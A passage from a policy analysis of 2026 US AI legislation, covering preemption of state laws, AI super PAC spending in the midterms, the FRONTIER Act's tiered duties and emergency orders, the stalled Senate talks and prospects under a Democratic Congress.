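The narrow deal has a lower break-even point but could still be the worse choice, because companies would gain less from it and might not support it. If the broader deal had a 40% chance of passing, its expected value would be 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The narrow deal would need a 22% chance of passing to be worth as much. On these numbers, a safety advocate who thought the narrow deal had only a 15% chance would do better with the broader one.

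Leicht and his critics also disagree about what would happen without a deal. If allies would drift away anyway, only the extra loss caused by the deal should count. Halving both losses in the first row would reduce the break-even chance from 25% to about 11%. On the other hand, waiting might bring a better offer. If waiting were worth 2, the broader deal would have to beat 2 instead of zero, so it would need a better than 50% chance of passing.

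Secrecy changes *l*. Suppose the loss from a failed attempt is 0.5 if the attempt stays hidden, 5 if allies discover it, and 2 if it was made openly. Secrecy then reduces the expected loss only if the chance of discovery is below one in three.

### Did the super PACs become as powerful as Leicht feared?

Leading the Future targeted people who worked on frontier safety. Its main target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. According to Citation Needed, the group copied the methods of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shared a strategist with it. Leading the Future had a separate arm for each party, so it could support candidates in both.

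A rival network, Public First, supported Bores. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to a related non-profit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) put the spending for him at nearly $19 million when other AI-focused groups are counted.

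Bores finished a close second in the June primary. His loss only weakly supports Leicht's fear, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Encode's Nathan Calvin noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat, and suggested the group knew it had not caused it. The race also showed that safety donors could outspend the other side in one place, but Leicht's point was that they could not do so everywhere.

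The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia instead criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, and won.

By the middle of the year, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website. Public First's candidates had also won every race except Bores's, which suggests that both networks often chose likely winners. Some of the advertising barely concerned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 in Texas on an advert that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent millions on Democratic primaries but often lost, according to Fortune (2026).

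The November elections went worse. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). In the general election, Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans supported by either AI network in close races also lost, so Public First could not claim a clear victory in those races.

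White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. This figure is better evidence about cryptocurrency than about AI, because cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of the $250 million.

A super PAC's power also depends on how much lawmakers fear it. Fairshake had influence in Congress largely because lawmakers thought it could defeat them, and White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) argues that Fairshake's losses have weakened that fear. The same reasoning should apply to Leading the Future. It had just over $20 million left after the elections, and its donors could easily replenish its funds. But Stan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

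Two of Leicht's predictions are harder to check. Nobody outside a congressional office would know if a call from Leading the Future had persuaded the office to stop meeting safety groups. There is also no clear case of a super PAC getting lawmakers to remove a frontier clause from a popular bill. The children's package that Blackburn negotiated had no such clause, and the federal audits in the Great American AI Act survived in reduced form in the FRONTIER Act.

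On balance, the elections weakened one of Leicht's main arguments for hurrying. Safety groups had less reason to fear losing access to Congress, and their allies had less reason to avoid them.

### Did frontier risk stay out of politics?

Leicht underestimated how much attention frontier risk would receive. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far greater hacking abilities than earlier ones. Bullock describes a sharp change in the attitude of the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing such risks. The White House ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. Senior officials also considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model.

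On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from public use.

Leicht had written that warning shots would not be enough to produce frontier policy. Mythos greatly affected what officials did and what lawmakers were willing to propose. But it had not led Congress to enact a frontier safety law by the November elections, so he could still be right about legislation.

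Leicht was more accurate about voters. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This shows broad demand for rules, but not that people had catastrophic risk in mind. Data centres were a more visible issue in November. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and anger about them helped Democrats win control of Congress. Leicht had named jobs and children, not data centres, as the rising concerns, but all three affect people's daily lives more directly than frontier risk does.

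The behaviour of allies also gives mixed support to Leicht's argument. The White House's June talks on children's legislation went much as Leicht had expected. Children's legislation, the popular issue, determined the terms, and the package included nothing for AI safety advocates.

The September letter asking the Senate for frontier safety standards is evidence against Leicht's argument, because Common Sense Media and other harms-focused groups signed it. Signing a letter takes little effort, and delaying one of their own bills to save a frontier clause would be a harder test. Even so, if Leicht were right, they would have had no reason to sign.

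The strongest evidence against making a deal in 2025 is how much the offers improved. Within ten months of Ball's proposal, the FRONTIER Act combined federal audits with much narrower preemption. Safety advocates did not have to give up their alliance to get that offer.

Leicht could fairly answer that an offer protects nobody until it becomes law. AI systems grew much more capable during those months, and a weaker federal law passed in 2025 would already have been in force when Mythos appeared. Waiting was worthwhile only if one of the better offers eventually passes.

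### What signing cost Trahan

Lori Trahan's experience shows what can happen to someone who openly accepts preemption. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that preempted state AI laws. Trahan had long supported stricter oversight of AI, and wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her to sign, according to Bullock. Two other Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, and two more Republicans also joined the release of the draft, Roll Call reported.

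Her own party's specialists rejected it the same day. The House Democrats' commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". It said many of the unions, civil society groups and companies it had been consulting agreed that the draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed the preemption, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and ARI.

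Lieu said he shared Trahan's sense of urgency, but told Roll Call that a sponsor has to "build a consensus" among members and outside groups. He was criticizing how she proceeded as well as the text, which suggests that negotiating a bill with the other side before showing it to allies can itself provoke opposition.

The dispute reached Massachusetts within two weeks. Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of Indivisible, a progressive network, asked Trahan to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They argued that regulators were already falling behind and that a three-year pause on state action would be dangerous. Michael Moore, a state senator, warned that the draft could weaken the state's consumer and privacy protections. Trahan replied that states would keep their authority over how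 AI is used, including cases of discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. Her critics doubted that the clause would preserve that authority, and Bullock's legal analysis gave their doubts some support.

The compromise also did not win Trahan the Republican leadership's support. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee chairman, not Obernolte, for AI legislation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry groups as well as from unions and civil society. Trahan had therefore taken on the loss that comes with a deal (*l* in the illustration) with little sign that it could pass (a low *p*).

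Her case is an imperfect guide for safety groups. A member of Congress answers to voters and can face a primary challenger, while an advocacy group mainly risks its access and reputation. The draft's preemption also reached beyond frontier safety, so the reaction to it cannot show how allies would respond to a narrow clause.

Trahan also seems to have recovered some support by narrowing the clause in the FRONTIER Act. Despite the angry response in June, several safety advocates later preferred the act to Anthropic's leaked draft, which suggests that allies may forgive an unpopular offer if its author corrects it quickly.

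The election reduced the value of her compromise in another way. In June, Axios predicted that if Democrats won the House, their own AI framework would probably replace her bipartisan deal and concede less on preemption. Lieu had promised to give House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries a framework by the end of the year. Democrats then won both chambers, though they will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills require 60 votes to advance.

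## Have bills aimed only at the most advanced models avoided the fight over state laws?

Bills limited to the most advanced models have narrowed the fight over state laws but not ended it. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act confines most of its preemption to catastrophic risk, so it would leave in place nearly all the state laws that harms-focused groups defend. In September three senators negotiated a bill with an equally narrow target that would also have overridden state AI laws, but they never published a text showing which ones. Congress had passed neither bill by early December, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

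### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers and what it requires

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers. A developer in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
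| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from models used internally |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safeguards continuously and report at least every six months |

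The 72-hour deadline is as short as any state's, and much shorter than the one in the Great American AI Act, the sponsors' June draft.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, while the licensed organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, using the same test as the June draft. If the organisation recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation then says whether it considers that response adequate. This partly addresses Bullock's complaint that the June draft did not clearly require a developer to act on a bad assessment. The bill itself still does not require the company to make the changes, but it directs the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

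The commerce secretary could also suspend the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

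Companies would get some protection in return. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat its June action against Anthropic's Fable 5 on that ground, the administration would have to use this procedure instead of export controls, and the company could ask for a hearing and then go to court.

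### What the bill says about state law

The bill's ban on new state duties covers catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban has no end date, whereas the preemption in the June draft would have expired after three years.

The clause is much narrower than the one in that draft, but it still poses problems for anyone who wants one-to-one preemption. The first is that, as in the June draft, preemption would begin on enactment, up to a year before large developers had to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The licensed assessments could start even later, because the Commerce Department must first license someone to do them.

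The mismatch between federal and state duties could also grow. A new Commerce Department official could raise the bill's revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would leave more developers with no duty to be audited under either federal or state law.

The wording on incident reports is broader than the bill's purpose. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause matches preemption to the subjects the bill regulates. But the text covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include any "material failure of a safety mitigation". Neither phrase mentions frontier models or catastrophes.

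Suppose a state required AI developers to report cases in which a chatbot's filters failed and an adult user came to serious harm. A developer could argue that the clause blocks that law, even if its models were far below the frontier and no federal reporting duty applied to it. The state could answer that the heading of this part refers to "frontier AI" and that the sponsors' summary refers to catastrophic risk. The state would probably have the better argument about what Congress intended, but the literal text would favor the developer. If the law concerned minors, the clause would not block it, because the bill exempts laws that protect them. The sponsors could resolve this ambiguity by adding a few words.

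The part on audits also covers more than audits. It applies to any state rule on catastrophic risk that makes a developer obtain certification, registration or other approval before training or releasing a model. States therefore could not license frontier models, although the bill creates no federal licence. A state could probably still require a shutdown mechanism, but it might find it harder to check that the mechanism worked, because the clause also covers assessments of compliance by anyone other than the developer.

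The bill leaves room for implied preemption. Its list of protected state laws begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the preemption section. A court could still find that a state law obstructs another part of the bill, such as the emergency orders. The bill also keeps the June draft's immunity from most state lawsuits for licensed assessors.

Most of these faults can be fixed, and none seriously threatens the laws on chatbots for children, automated decisions or artists' voices that dominated the argument in June. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In the same announcement, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard".

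The bill's remaining opponents dislike that promise, since the attorneys general and advocacy groups who wrote to Congress in September objected to any federal limit on how strict state AI laws can be, even one that covers only frontier safety.

### The Senate talks

In separate Senate talks, John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, chairman of the Commerce Committee, negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

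On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The next day, Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, and that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns.

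Reuters obtained the main terms from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Summarising that reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) writes that developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

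This would go beyond SB 53, because it would let the government argue that a company's safety plan was itself unreasonable.

The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop a release too, but only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. The Senate version might have let officials act earlier, but the negotiators had not settled how strong its blocking power would be.

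In return, the bill would override state AI laws. Stan saw the main fight as one over who would run the safety tests, not over state laws. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

The negotiators were also running out of time. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the chance to act before the elections had almost gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation.

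Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill, so any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

### Did the override cause the standstill?

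The bill's text has not been published, so nobody outside the talks can say how far it would have overridden state laws. Cruz said it dealt with catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear threats, which would fit a narrow clause like the FRONTIER Act's. But he also wrote the Senate's broad moratorium in 2025, which suggests the override could have been wider. The June draft showed that a bill can impose duties on three companies and still stop states from regulating thousands.

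The evidence suggests that the override was a secondary issue. The disputes reporters identified were about testing and how far the safety rules should go. Klobuchar also kept negotiating over a bill that included an override, so preemption alone had not driven her away. She may have accepted the override only if it stayed narrow, or put off that argument until the senators had settled the federal rules.

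Cantwell's part is less clear. She had led the opposition to the 2025 moratorium, so she had an obvious reason to distrust an override that Cruz had helped design. But Gold presented her intervention as part of the disagreement over how far the bill should go, which may have included preemption without being mainly about it.

The episode gives safety advocates reason not to assume that narrow preemption would be enough to get a bill passed. Senators could agree on how far to override state laws and still disagree about whether government experts should test the models. For the same reason, the standstill is poor evidence that preemption makes a federal safety law impossible.

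The stronger powers under discussion could create a new problem for state law even with a narrow clause. Suppose the government tested a model and allowed its release, and the model then injured someone. The developer might argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a state lawsuit over the same design conflicts with the federal decision. Congress would need to say that passing a federal test does not protect a company from such claims.

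### What the elections changed

The lame-duck session was Republicans' last chance to pass a bill while they controlled both chambers. The quickest route was again to attach it to a must-pass bill, as they had tried to do with preemption and the annual defence bill in November 2025. An ordinary bill would need some Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats had little reason to provide them when they could write their own bill a few weeks later. In early December, Trahan was still urging Congress to turn the agreement on catastrophic risk into law.

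From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) notes that they will also take over the committees. Cantwell would normally be next in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. A broad moratorium therefore has almost no chance of passing by itself, and its supporters would have to offer something in exchange for it.

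Democrats still cannot pass whatever they like. On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, put their possible totals at 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even on these early, favourable counts, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members if everyone voted.

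The president's signature becomes the main thing that supporters of preemption can offer in a deal. Before the election, a Democrat who wanted federal safety rules had to offer preemption to get Republican leaders to consider them, as Trahan did in June. Now Democrats can write the rules first and offer only as much preemption as they need to win over a few Republican senators and Trump. That favours preemption limited to frontier models, or federal minimum standards with no preemption. The White House could still ask for broader preemption, since it can threaten a veto and its earlier proposals went well beyond frontier safety.

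Trahan has already raised her demands. In an essay of 1 December, Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, called requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act "table stakes", meaning the minimum for joining the debate. In July they had seemed the most she could get from a Republican Congress. Her updated bill would:

- place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies
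- make developers report near misses as well as actual incidents
- let the government order particular corrections, or pause a model, when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately

The last power would cover cases where a company ignores recommendations, which is a gap in the July bill. It could also let officials act before a catastrophe was imminent.

These changes improve what a deal would offer at the federal level, but they do not by themselves make preemption fairer to states. If the July clause stays, the updated bill would still displace the three state laws whose survival Trahan celebrates in the same essay. She calls state rules a blueprint for building public trust and notes that California will soon certify the evaluators who work with frontier developers. Under the July clause, California could probably keep certifying evaluators, since that places no duty on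 developers, but it could not require developers to hire them.

Growing state activity gives companies their own reason to want a deal soon. Trahan reports that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act and that legislators in many states are asking how far they can go. Bracy also expected more state activity after Democratic victories in governors' races. As states do more, a national standard becomes more valuable to developers, and they will accept strict federal rules in exchange for less preemption.

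### A federal standard or deadlock?

Hashim gives the most optimistic forecast. He expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could discredit the advisers who steered him away from regulation, and because AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. The second reason is stronger, because companies respond to who will regulate them, while new advisers would be only one influence on a president who has opposed most AI rules.

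Others expect the veto to result in a weaker law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must satisfy an administration that prefers light regulation. On this view, divided government could produce modest rules that both sides can accept. Safety advocates would then face the trade they most dislike, losing state laws on frontier safety in exchange for a federal law that is no stronger.

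Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, fears that Congress will produce very little. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises his comparison with social media, which Congress debated for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation. Judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating. Newton thinks the stakes are higher with AI and that the technology is moving much faster.

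Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to remain but thinks the new Congress could create a federal standard. Both could happen if Congress regulated only frontier safety, since states would keep their own rules on most other uses of AI.

A law in 2027 is more likely than it was in September, but Hashim seems too confident about his timetable. The Senate negotiators failed to agree on who should test models even when both parties wanted a bill, and a stricter bill gives Trump more reason to veto it. The most likely way past a veto is still a trade in which Democrats accept some preemption of state laws on frontier safety.

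Deadlock would hurt safety advocates more than harms-focused groups. State laws on chatbots, consumer protection and automated decisions would stay in force, although the Justice Department could keep challenging them in court. Harms-focused groups could accept that for two years. Safety advocates would keep SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but there would be no federal power to inspect and stop dangerous models, and no state law provides one. They therefore have more reason than their allies to make concessions for a deal, even in a Congress that is friendlier to both.
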